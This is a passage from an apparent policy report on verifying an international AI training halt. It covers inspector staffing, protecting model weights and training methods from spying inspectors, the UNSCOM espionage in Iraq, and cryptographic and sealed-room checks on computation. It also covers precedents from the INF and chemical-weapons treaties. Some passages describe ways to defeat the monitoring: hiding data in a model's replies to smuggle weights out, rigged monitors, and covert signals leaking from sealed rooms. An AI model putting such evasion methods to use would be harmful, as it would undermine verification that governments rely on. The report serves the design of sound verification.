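States might accept an automatic request for an explanation more readily than an automatic visit. The operator would have to explain any anomaly within a day or so. If the explanation was inadequate, the state would open the relevant part of the sealed log, and inspectors would come only if that didn't resolve the matter either. In a similar example from Daley, a jointly run secretariat receives tamper-evident records and requests managed access if they show signs of a violation, and the parties agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it. Human officials would still make the request, but not on behalf of the rival government. The agreement could provide that a training permit lapses if the state refuses to answer.

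### Finding and keeping inspectors

Inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior frontier AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most people who could evaluate frontier systems already work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

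The number of inspectors depends on how much of the time they must be present. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector at each of Epoch's 99 sites at all times would therefore take about 1,000 inspectors, ten times as many as the OPCW has. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the same arrangement at the 99 sites would take only about 200. Good cameras and seals could therefore save hundreds of salaries by making constant presence unnecessary.

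Governments could afford either number. A thousand inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $500 million a year, a sixth of the price of 100,000 H100s at Baker's figure of $30,000 apiece. It would be harder to justify paying inspectors several times as much as their colleagues in other international agencies. But most of the staff wouldn't need to be AI engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry that inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present. An agreement that limits computation mostly avoids such judgments. Technicians can count chips, trace cables and check seals, while a smaller group of specialists examines logs and re-runs.

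Those specialists would be the hardest to keep. The OPCW limits most of its inspectors to seven years and loses experience as a result. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would regularly lose people who had seen several companies' training methods, and those companies' competitors could hire them. Letting inspectors stay longer and requiring a paid waiting period before any move to industry would reduce that risk.

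Inspection methods would go out of date faster for AI than they have for chemical weapons. The chemical procedures of 1997 largely still work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' estimate. The check that cables are slow, for example, works only while training needs fast ones. If every change in method required a new ratification, inspectors would soon be using outdated checks. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical agency change some limits immediately when delay would be a security risk, but the change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Inspection methods could follow the same procedure. But under it, a state that had agreed to cameras and seals might later face a demand for its code, so the treaty itself should fix what a state may shield and leave only the choice of instruments to the faster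 procedure.

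## Protecting model weights, algorithms and military work from inspectors

A treaty can list what a state may shield, but dishonest inspectors could still try to take it. They might copy a model's weights, learn how a company trains its models, find out what customers or the armed forces are computing, or gather information about the site for a later attack. Companies already run some risk of each of these losses, so a government would care about how much inspections add to that risk.

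### The theft risk without inspectors

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, was co-written with the head of the security firm Irregular. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and describes five security levels for AI developers. A company at level 3 can withstand criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At level 5, it might withstand a leading state that had made it a priority target.

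The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier companies are between security levels 2 and 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, puts them at about level 3. Outsiders can't check these estimates because companies don't publish their levels, but both imply that a determined state could probably break in. Even a detailed standard for level 5 is new, with the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) released in May 2026.

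If a rival has a probability *q* of stealing a secret anyway, and inspections would independently leak it with probability *r*, inspections add *r*(1 − *q*) to the risk. In a hypothetical case where *r* is 0.1, inspections add 0.05 if the rival already has an even chance of stealing the secret, and 0.095 if better defenses have cut that chance to 0.05. A government whose companies have just paid for level 5 security might therefore object to inspectors more strongly than one whose companies are still at level 3.

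### What an inspection could give away

A model's weights are too large to memorize. Llama 4 Maverick's fill about 400 gigabytes, so an inspector would need a storage drive, a network connection or a rigged monitoring device to steal them. A company can't take back weights once a rival has them, although this risk doesn't apply to a company that publishes its weights. A stolen model usually loses value quickly because better ones replace it. During a training halt, it would stay near the frontier for longer, and the thief would have a model that it could otherwise have obtained only by training one in violation of the halt.

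Training methods are much easier to carry away than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Someone may be able to learn a method from a conversation or a glance at a screen, and methods are spread across a company's documents, code and staff. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even weak adversaries could obtain methods through people. Companies therefore already run a high risk of losing their methods, and inspectors would add to the number of people who might reveal them.

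The harm from losing a method can last for years. A stolen method that halves the computation a rival needs is worth about eight months of ordinary progress at the 2012–2023 pace of algorithmic improvement, unless the rival would have found it anyway. Such a method would be worth even more under an agreement that caps computation, because better methods would be the main way to get ahead without breaking the cap.

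Inspectors could learn about customers' or military work from logs, network traffic or the samples they re-run. Even a log without any content can reveal a coming operation if a military unit's chips become busy just before it. A hospital's records stay sensitive for decades, while a list of places the air force is studying this week may be useless in a month. Armed forces probably protect secret work better than AI companies protect their models, so inspections would add more risk for military secrets than for models.

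Inspectors cannot do their job without learning about the site. Satellites already show the outside of the building, but inspectors would also see the guards' routines, the power and cooling systems, and the network. Their knowledge of the building's layout would stay accurate for years, because a company cannot change a layout as quickly as a password. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, lists seven risks of admitting outside evaluators, including stolen login credentials and access that persists after it should have ended. The study covers private evaluators, and a foreign intelligence service would have more use for such credentials and access than they would.

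### Spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

Governments that fear spying by inspectors can point to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. American intelligence agencies appear to have used it to spy in two separate operations.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about one of them, code-named Shake the Tree. It used commercial scanners to pick up the radio messages Iraqi security services sent to direct the hiding of weapons. The Clinton administration confirmed in January 1999 that it had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Washington passed the parts relevant to disarmament to Richard Butler, UNSCOM's Australian chairman, and his American deputy, and kept the rest to itself. The rest was valuable because the same services guarded Saddam Hussein.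 Press reports claimed that this intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

Gellman (1999) revealed the other operation in the Washington Post, relying on documents and unnamed government employees. In March 1996, UNSCOM began sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built and serviced the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside that could intercept microwave communications between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These communications had little to do with banned weapons. Officials had considered that discovery could discredit arms control, but judged it unlikely enough to accept the risk. They told neither Butler nor his Swedish predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, although the CIA reportedly told the deputy.

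Butler had categorically denied the first reports of spying, and the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) said that Kofi Annan had "no evidence of any kind." A senior American official said in January that Washington had put no agents on UN teams. After Gellman presented his findings, government spokesmen declined to repeat any categorical denial. Ekeus still doubted the antenna story, because Iraqi technicians constantly took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. According to The Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors*, by 2002 he was accusing the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections, including to track Saddam's movements. The evidence for the hidden antennas is strong, but Washington never confirmed them, although it had confirmed the scanners.

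Iraq had already withdrawn the inspectors' access before these revelations. It banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM left just before the December air strikes. But the revelations made it harder for them to return. In January, diplomats said the system's chances of survival were fading (Crossette, 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*). RFE/RL reported that Russia and China wanted Butler replaced and that France wanted a system that didn't rely on officials lent by governments. In March, a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*).

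Iraq was still keeping inspectors out when the Security Council ordered renewed inspections on 8 November 2002 (Denny, *Ex-Inspector Calls U.N. Iraq Resolution a Wonderful Document*, 2002). Two months earlier, Iraq had sent the Council a letter citing Ekeus's accusation, reproduced in Scoop's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002). Iraq would probably have resisted anyway while sanctions lasted, so nobody can say how much of the four-year gap in inspections the spying caused.

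A State Department spokesman argued at the time that Iraq set no precedent, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. An AI agreement would be voluntary too, but that would not make its inspectors less tempted to spy. The Iraq case gives states reason to worry about the monitoring equipment in data centers, and the people who repair it, at least as much as about the visiting inspectors.

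### Checking a computation without reading it

Several techniques would let inspectors check what a cluster has done without seeing its code, data or weights. In the combined process, equipment records evidence in a form nobody can read, and a sealed set of machines later examines a small part of it.

The recording relies on cryptographic commitments, the same kind of digital fingerprint that would reveal a change to a sealed log. The company keeps its files, and the inspectors keep only a fingerprint of each, which a hash function computes from the file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a file from its fingerprint, but inspectors could guess the contents of a short or predictable file and check whether the fingerprints match. To prevent this, the company adds a secret random string to the file before the fingerprint is computed.

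Computers have used hashing for decades, so it is the most mature of these protections. Its main drawback is that the company has to keep everything it might later have to produce, for as long as the agreement requires. At an inference site, that could include customers' conversations that the company would otherwise have deleted. The archive would also attract criminals.

A network recorder could make these commitments automatically, so that inspectors don't have to rely on the company's own logs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. It works as follows:

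1. It overwrites the parts of each message's address label that could carry a hidden signal, and sends messages out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the contents and sends only that to the inspectors.
3. A glass splitter on the inspectors' cable gives the company a copy of everything they receive. The company computes the same fingerprints itself and can see whether the device has sent anything else.

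Nobody has built the complete device. The software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have already built hardware that cleans messages at the higher speed, so the gap is less serious than it looks. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

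A harder problem is that a company could hide information in its model's replies. In the worst case, it could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days. The company would be sending the information to itself, so the leak threatens the reliability of the check more than the company's secrets. But an inspector who doesn't trust the recorder is likely to ask to see more.

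Inspectors pick some of the fingerprints at random and send their selection into a sealed room inside the data center, over a cable that carries signals only inwards. The company supplies the corresponding data, which never leaves the building. Machines in the room check that the data matches the fingerprints, repeat the declared computation and compare the results. Checking about 3,000 samples would give a 95% chance of catching a company that had misreported one record in a thousand.

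Re-running a computation exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, argues that this is manageable for inference if the company records details such as how many requests the chips handled together. He has demonstrated it on a small model, and DeepSeek has published software that makes its own model's calculations repeatable. A commenter on the draft accepted the argument for inference but objected that training is harder. Cankaya also suggests starting with inference, so his proposal offers little reassurance to a state that wants permission to train.

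### An answer of one word

Inspectors would learn only whether the work passed. In Cankaya's overview, the sealed room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Each cluster processes the same data independently, and a result leaves the room only if all the clusters produce it.

Nuclear arms control offers models for protecting secrets during inspections. CIVET, for example, analyzes radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed, not the measurements that would reveal its design. For AI, engineers have yet to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure, according to Baker's overview. The overview, a working draft, also leaves open how to install the machines, supply them with power and feed in data safely.

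Even a one-word answer can reveal sensitive information, depending on the question. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish among about a million possibilities. Inspectors who could write their own tests might ask whether a company used a particular training method, then narrow down the details. Both sides should therefore approve each test before it enters the room, and the machines should run only programs that both have signed.

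False alarms could expose secrets as well. Suppose inspectors check 3,000 samples a month and an illustrative one in a thousand fails because of a technical fault. About three times a month, the two sides would have to investigate a mismatch, and a person might end up reading the code. A rigged machine could also leak information by failing, since each failure is a signal. The overview recommends agreeing on a maximum number of faults, beyond which someone investigates the equipment.

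Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the sealed room unnecessary, because the company could prove mathematically that its records satisfy the rules without letting an inspector's machine touch them. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. That is slow, but inspectors need proofs for only a sample of requests. By the overview's calculation, 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce enough proofs in a day to rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The calculation applies to inference with a small model, and making proofs reproduce a chip's exact rounding remains an unsolved problem.

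### Who checks the checking equipment

Neither the United States nor China will trust any of this equipment if the other builds it. If China builds the monitor for a data center in Texas, the United States will suspect that it also collects secrets, while China will suspect that an American-built monitor reports false data.

Open designs and joint oversight of manufacturing would expose crude tampering. But a sophisticated saboteur can alter a chip's chemistry without changing its visible layout, and even an electron microscope may miss the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

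Random selection makes cheating riskier. Suppose the inspecting state delivers 20 monitors, and the host picks ten at random to take apart and installs the rest. A single rigged monitor has an even chance of being installed. If three are rigged, the chance that all three are installed is about one in ten. But random selection works only if dismantling a rigged monitor would reveal the tampering, so it can't solve the problem of the altered chip.

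The host can also examine the inspectors' tools before they enter, as the chemical treaty allows. This should keep out an ordinary camera or radio transmitter. But if Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly dismantled the relay stations without recognizing the antennas. The American operatives also returned repeatedly for "maintenance." For AI monitors, a mixed team should do every repair and draw the spare parts at random from a stock that both sides have tested.

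A more promising answer is for each side to run its own processors, so that they don't have to trust the same chip. The only parts both must trust are simple ones, such as the glass splitters that show each side what the other receives. A splitter can be two strands of glass fused together, with no software to corrupt. If the Chinese processor in Texas sends anything except the expected fingerprints, the American one will detect it.

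Secrets could still leak out of the sealed room, because a rigged processor might send signals by radio or through the power lines. Guarding a whole data center against this would be expensive, but the room where machines handle the secrets could be as small as three server racks. A sealed room seems the best available option, although no one has tested it against an intelligence agency determined to defeat it.

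### Choosing, escorting and punishing people

Vetting and escorts could be used now. Escorts can stop an inspector from photographing a screen or plugging in a drive, but not from remembering what was on the screen. To protect training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore prioritize compartmentalization, which lets each person see only a small part of the information. An inspectorate could have one team check cables and another examine re-runs, and bar anyone who had seen one company's code from inspecting its competitors. It would then need even more specialists, and each would learn more secrets the longer they stayed.

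The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the team that carries out a challenge inspection. An agreement that relies on American and Chinese inspectors can't use that rule, and nationality is a poor guide to loyalty anyway. Permanent international staff would have been less exposed to US influence than the experts Washington lent to UNSCOM. If the two governments insist on using their own inspectors, mixed teams would help because their members would watch one another.

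Penalties for breaking confidentiality work best against people and companies that a court can reach. Hurel and colleagues recommend contractual controls for private evaluators, which make sense because an evaluator that broke them could lose its business. But an inspector who spies for a government can return home and be rewarded, so the penalty would have to fall on the government, for example by suspending its own permission to train.

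Such a penalty deters spying only if the penalty multiplied by the probability of discovery exceeds the expected gain, so a one-in-ten chance of discovery requires a penalty more than ten times the gain. The antennas in Iraq stayed out of the newspapers for about three years, and when the story came out, UNSCOM suffered most. An automatic penalty would also tempt governments to invent accusations. Iraq complained of spies while it was hiding weapons programs, and both sides' charges seem to have been true. Someone other than the accuser would have to judge the evidence.

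### The secrets that would still be at risk

Engineers can keep hidden signals from a sealed room below one kilobit per second far more easily than they can eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a thief would need about 100 years to transmit a 400-gigabyte model, but only 80 seconds to transmit a ten-kilobyte description of a training method.

The risk of losing weights could therefore become small if inspectors never handle storage devices and the cables leaving the room carry only fingerprints and verdicts. These measures would also protect the content of customers' and military work, but inspectors would still see how much computing is done and when, which they need to know to enforce a limit. They could also learn about the building, because they have to enter its halls to count the chips.

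Training methods are the hardest to protect. Machines could check training without revealing the methods to inspectors if both governments approved every test and re-running training computations worked reliably, but neither the machines nor the re-runs are ready. Until they are, checking more than the quantity of computation may require people to read a company's code. A government that wants to resume frontier training soon will have to decide whether permission is worth the risk of losing the methods that give its companies their lead.

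## What governments have accepted and refused in earlier inspection agreements

Even if engineers could protect every secret in a data center, a government could still keep inspectors out. Each state has supreme authority over its own territory, so another state's officials can't inspect anything there without its consent. Governments usually give that consent in advance, by treaty. A government that later turns inspectors away breaks the treaty, but nobody can make it admit them without using force. Sovereignty therefore gives a government a reason to refuse consent, but it doesn't make inspections illegal once the government has agreed to them. Even Iraq, which had little choice, formally accepted UN inspectors as a condition of the 1991 ceasefire.

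Secrecy is the most familiar reason for refusing inspections. The American Conservative's *When We Were Nuclear Inspectors* attributes decades of Soviet refusals to a fear that American inspectors would be spies. Prestige also matters, because a government that admits foreign officials while its rival admits none looks less trusted. Another concern is precedent. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* noted that inspection rules for chemical weapons could become a model for biological weapons, whose 1972 treaty had no inspection rules. A state that would tolerate inspectors in one kind of building might still refuse them because it expects a request to see another kind.

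### From Soviet refusal to the 1987 missile treaty

By the late 1980s, the United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019), an official American history. The Soviet Union gave way gradually. In 1982 it offered to let inspectors watch the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles. In September 1986 it joined 34 other countries in the Stockholm Document, which let teams of four officers inspect large military exercises. The host couldn't refuse, but each country could make only one inspection a year outside its own alliance. Governments carried out five of these inspections in 1987.

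The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed Soviet teams to inspect 31 American sites and American teams to inspect 130 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union accepted the imbalance because it had more missiles in more places.

The United States had expected inspections to be the main obstacle, but in April 1987 the Soviet negotiator Alexei Obukhov called for "verification and inspection everywhere," as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal* reported. That summer Reagan pulled back, in what Time called his "retreat on verification." The final INF Treaty covered only the sites each side had listed, and General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspections, said afterwards that it was not "an anytime/anywhere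 regime."

Inspectors making short-notice visits got fast access to the sites listed under the INF Treaty. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the inspecting side announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but named the site only once its team was in the country. The host then had an hour to stop any missiles from leaving and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a host can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Governments seem to accept fast inspections more easily when they have chosen which buildings are covered.

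Other rules limited what the inspectors could take away. They brought cameras, but their hosts took the photographs when asked. The inspectors' reports recorded facts and unresolved questions, and only governments could judge whether the other side had complied. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, and later 10.

The Americans working on the INF Treaty found it hard to decide when its checks were good enough. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an American diplomat recalls that whenever his team closed a loophole, it would think of a way around the new rule. The work stalled until the team accepted an imperfect system. Negotiators on AI will have the same difficulty, since nobody can rule out every small hidden cluster.

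### Thirteen years at the factory gates

The INF Treaty also let each side post up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's factories. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that on 2 July 1988, 24 Americans arrived in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah. They could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they couldn't enter the factory.

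The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. One difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. American inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20, and use an imaging device to measure the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have it opened.

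Inspecting the gates at Votkinsk was enough because a finished missile had to leave through one. Inspectors at the gates of a data center could detect chips entering or leaving, but they would learn nothing about the workload. Votkinsk is good evidence that a government will let foreign inspectors live beside a sensitive site for years, but much weaker evidence that it will let them examine the work inside.

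The Utah factory belonged to a private company, Hercules, which had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987. The United States offered the site mainly to make the obligation mutual. Hercules kept producing other rocket motors while Soviet inspectors monitored the exit. According to Harahan, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and preparing the site included building a two-mile fence and a new exit road. A company can evidently keep a busy plant running under foreign inspection, at least when the inspectors stay outside.

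Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. Over the 13 years, the United States carried out 540 INF inspections and the other parties 311, according to the US government's International Information Programs. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, the later treaty on long-range missiles. The Arms Control Association also noted that Russia had never used its right to continuous monitoring under START. This suggests that Moscow cared more about having equal rights than about what its inspectors could see in Utah.

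Moscow had several reasons to agree to all this. The treaty removed American missiles that could reach vital Soviet targets within minutes of launch. Gorbachev was also less inclined than his predecessors to accept his generals' claims about secrecy. Moscow accepted monitoring at Votkinsk because it wanted to go on making the SS-25, and the United States couldn't otherwise be sure that SS-20s weren't leaving in SS-25 canisters. Soviet negotiators themselves proposed the measuring and imaging equipment. The monitoring would stop in both countries if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled the SS-20.

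Votkinsk is probably the closest precedent for accepting inspections in return for permission to train. The Soviet Union wanted to continue an activity that closely resembled a forbidden one, and it accepted inspectors for as long as the activity lasted. But those inspectors could look for a visible difference, whereas permitted and forbidden training runs can use the same chips in the same building.

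### The American proposal that Moscow accepted

On 18 April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of a chemical weapons treaty in Geneva. Under Article X, any member could demand to inspect another's government facilities at 48 hours' notice, and the other couldn't refuse. *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (Moss, 2001) calls this an "open invitation" to inspect. According to an article published by the U.S. Army, the position became known as "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal."

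The phrase overstated the offer, because Article XI still let a state refuse inspections of facilities that its government didn't own. The Soviet Union objected that this would expose almost all of its own chemical plants and exempt much of American industry, which was private. Moss thinks the Americans chose the wording to avoid trouble with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses in the United States from unreasonable searches. A data-center treaty with the same wording would be similarly lopsided, since it would exempt most of the largest American clusters but cover those of China's state-owned telecom companies.

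Soviet officials also doubted that the offer was sincere. A 1984 Soviet text, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, claims that Washington had presented the draft to prevent further progress. That was propaganda, but Washington did hold firmly to its demand for mandatory, short-notice inspections. It repeated the demand in February 1986, when it rejected Gorbachev's proposal for an interim ban on spreading chemical weapons.

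The Soviet Union did not admit to having chemical weapons until 1987. In August of that year its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced in Geneva that his government would accept mandatory challenge inspections with no right of refusal. That December the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the Soviets had, "contrary to expectations," accepted all the major provisions of the 1984 American verification plan.

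The Americans responded cautiously. In November, Soviet experts visiting an army depot in Utah said that a treaty was close, but the chief American negotiator, Max Friedersdorf, called this "overly optimistic," according to NZPA-Reuter's *Arms experts at odds over pact*. The negotiations lasted until 1992. Washington gave up its own demand in July 1991, when it joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing that the inspected state be allowed to negotiate how much inspectors would see. The final treaty took the same approach, called managed access.

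One explanation is that Washington had demanded so much because it expected Moscow to refuse. Such an offer commits a government to nothing as long as the other side refuses, and it makes the other side look guilty. Another explanation is that American officials were sincere but had never seriously considered Soviet inspectors in their own secret facilities. The missile talks had gone the same way. Under either explanation, the American offer was a poor guide to what the United States would accept.

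What a government allows at its own sites is a better guide to what it will accept than what it proposes, because a government that refuses access to friendly inspectors is unlikely to grant it to hostile ones. The United States and the Soviet Union both rehearsed INF inspections on their own territory before the real ones began. If Washington or Beijing proposes unrestricted access to data centers, the other should ask it to hold a trial inspection at one of its own, preferably one with a hall used for military work, and to publish the rules its officials were willing to follow.

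Moss credits the chemical treaty mostly to political change in the Soviet Union, rather than to the general wish for a compromise. If he is right, years may pass before a government is ready to accept even well-designed inspections, but the inspections still have to be ready by then. Negotiators in 1987 could draw on inspection terms that diplomats had argued over for years, whereas nobody has yet tried most of the proposed checks on AI workloads at full scale.

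### What nuclear-armed states offer the IAEA

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under the IAEA's safeguards, which combine accounting checks with inspections. It does not require this of the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Each of the five has instead accepted a much weaker form of inspection through a voluntary offer, under which it lists some civilian facilities and the IAEA may choose which of them to inspect. The American agreement came into force in 1980, the Soviet one in 1985 and the Chinese one in 1989.

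These offers exclude the weapons programs, and a state can keep any other facility off the list or remove it later. The IAEA inspects only a few of the facilities on offer, partly because it has better uses for its budget. Inspections of power stations in these countries can't show how many warheads each country has, and they aren't meant to. The United States kept a national-security exclusion when it later accepted the Additional Protocol, a broader inspection agreement.

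Countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so in 1967 President Johnson promised to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors. This concession to concerns about prestige and commercial fairness helped persuade other countries to accept far stricter terms.

The United States and China could make similar offers for AI, each listing a few commercial data centers. That would let inspectors practice and reassure other countries. But it would give almost no grounds for lifting a training halt, because a state that wanted to cheat would use a site it hadn't listed. The offers might do harm if a government presented them to its public as verification.

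Using chips as an incentive could create a similar inequality. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that countries be allowed to import advanced AI chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation. This would put strong pressure on countries that depend on imports, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The pressure on China would weaken as Chinese manufacturers improved.

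### What the record of signed treaties leaves out

Andersson Sundén and colleagues sort the inspectors in Uppsala University's database of arms control treaties into those the parties send to each other, those who work for a body the treaty creates, and those the parties borrow from an existing organisation. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an organisation 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. The researchers reason that two governments can arrange to inspect each other but a hundred can't easily do so, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

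The database also contains ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as spy satellites, and seven that forbid hiding things from them. All 17 are in bilateral treaties, so protecting satellite monitoring in a multilateral AI agreement, as the paper recommends, would be new. In a treaty between only the United States and China, such a clause would be conventional, and it wouldn't require either country to admit inspectors.

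These figures cover only agreements that governments concluded, so they don't measure how often a demand for inspections prevented one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments had demanded resident inspectors in 20 negotiations and that 16 of the negotiations failed. The database would record four treaties with resident inspectors, the same as if there had been only four negotiations and all had succeeded, although the first history would be much less encouraging.

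Known cases missing from the data include the failed 1963 attempt to ban underground nuclear tests and the failed attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons. The mechanisms governments accepted may also have been the ones that threatened them least. The data are useful for choosing who should inspect once states have agreed to inspections, but much less useful for predicting whether they will agree.

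### When several governments have a claim to the same data center

The INF Treaty shows how to arrange inspections at sites in countries that are not parties to the treaty. In 1987 many of the American missiles it covered were in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. None of the five was a party, and Soviet inspectors needed their consent to enter their territory. The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with all five on 11 December 1987, three days after the main treaty.

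According to Richter, the hosts controlled their airspace and the inspectors' routes, could send their own escorts, and could in some circumstances reject a named inspector. In return, they had to issue visas, approve flights within 90 minutes and get the team to the site within nine hours. They acquired no rights or duties under the main treaty, and the United States remained responsible for compliance.

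Data centers raise the same problem on a larger scale. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, their share of investment was 56%. The study used investment as a rough proxy for computing power. Another estimate puts 54% of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the American government might reach about 76% of the total through its territory or its companies.

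The total is only a first estimate. The data end in 2024, information on China is sparse, and the researchers couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the investment. "Reach" is also too strong a word. A state may regulate both what happens on its territory and its own companies abroad, so two governments can have valid claims to the same building. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control and the United States would probably have to negotiate with the host countries.

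Suppose an American company runs a data center in Norway and rents its chips to a Japanese AI developer and a French hospital. The United States and China have agreed to a training halt, and China wants its inspectors to check the site.

| Who agrees | What the agreement provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Visas, entry to the site and local legal powers | Records that the company keeps in the United States |
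| The United States | Orders to the company to keep records and cooperate | Permission for Chinese officials to enter Norway |
| The American company | Keys, staff and logs | Its customers' permission to show their code and data |
| The Japanese and French customers | Access to their own work | Any right to admit inspectors to the building |

Norway must consent, because only Norway can let Chinese officials into the country. American consent is nearly as important, because it makes the US government answerable if the company obstructs the inspection. The company's cooperation matters in practice even where a law can compel it. The customers cannot veto the visit, but contracts and privacy laws protect them. The simplest solution is to measure the amount of computation without reading its content, and to write the necessary permissions into future rental contracts.

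If the agreement binds only the United States and China, it must also specify whether a Japanese company's training run on American-operated chips in Norway counts against the limit. If it doesn't count, an American or Chinese developer could train through a foreign partner. The safest rule would count a run if either the site's operator or the developer came from a state that had joined the halt. Japan would probably object to a limit it hadn't accepted, which is a reason to include it in the negotiations early.

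The missile case was easier in one respect, because the American government owned its missiles and could take them home if a host refused to cooperate. It doesn't own the data center in Norway, but it could forbid American companies to operate large clusters in any country that hadn't agreed to admit the inspectors. That would give hosts that want American investment a strong reason to sign. The rule wouldn't apply to sites that local or other foreign companies run. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion in projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Inspectors could enter those sites only if the host governments joined the agreement.

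## Winning the consent of the firms: the chemical industry and the AI developers

A government can sign an inspection agreement without asking the companies that own the sites. But those companies can then lobby against ratification, go to court, or cooperate so grudgingly that inspectors learn little. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to win over one of the largest industries in the United States, and by 1997 the main chemical trade association was campaigning for the treaty.

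### From poison gas to the negotiating table

Chemical companies hadn't always favored arms control. Some made poison gas during the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such gas in war. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's technology advisers, dates the change in attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their reputations.

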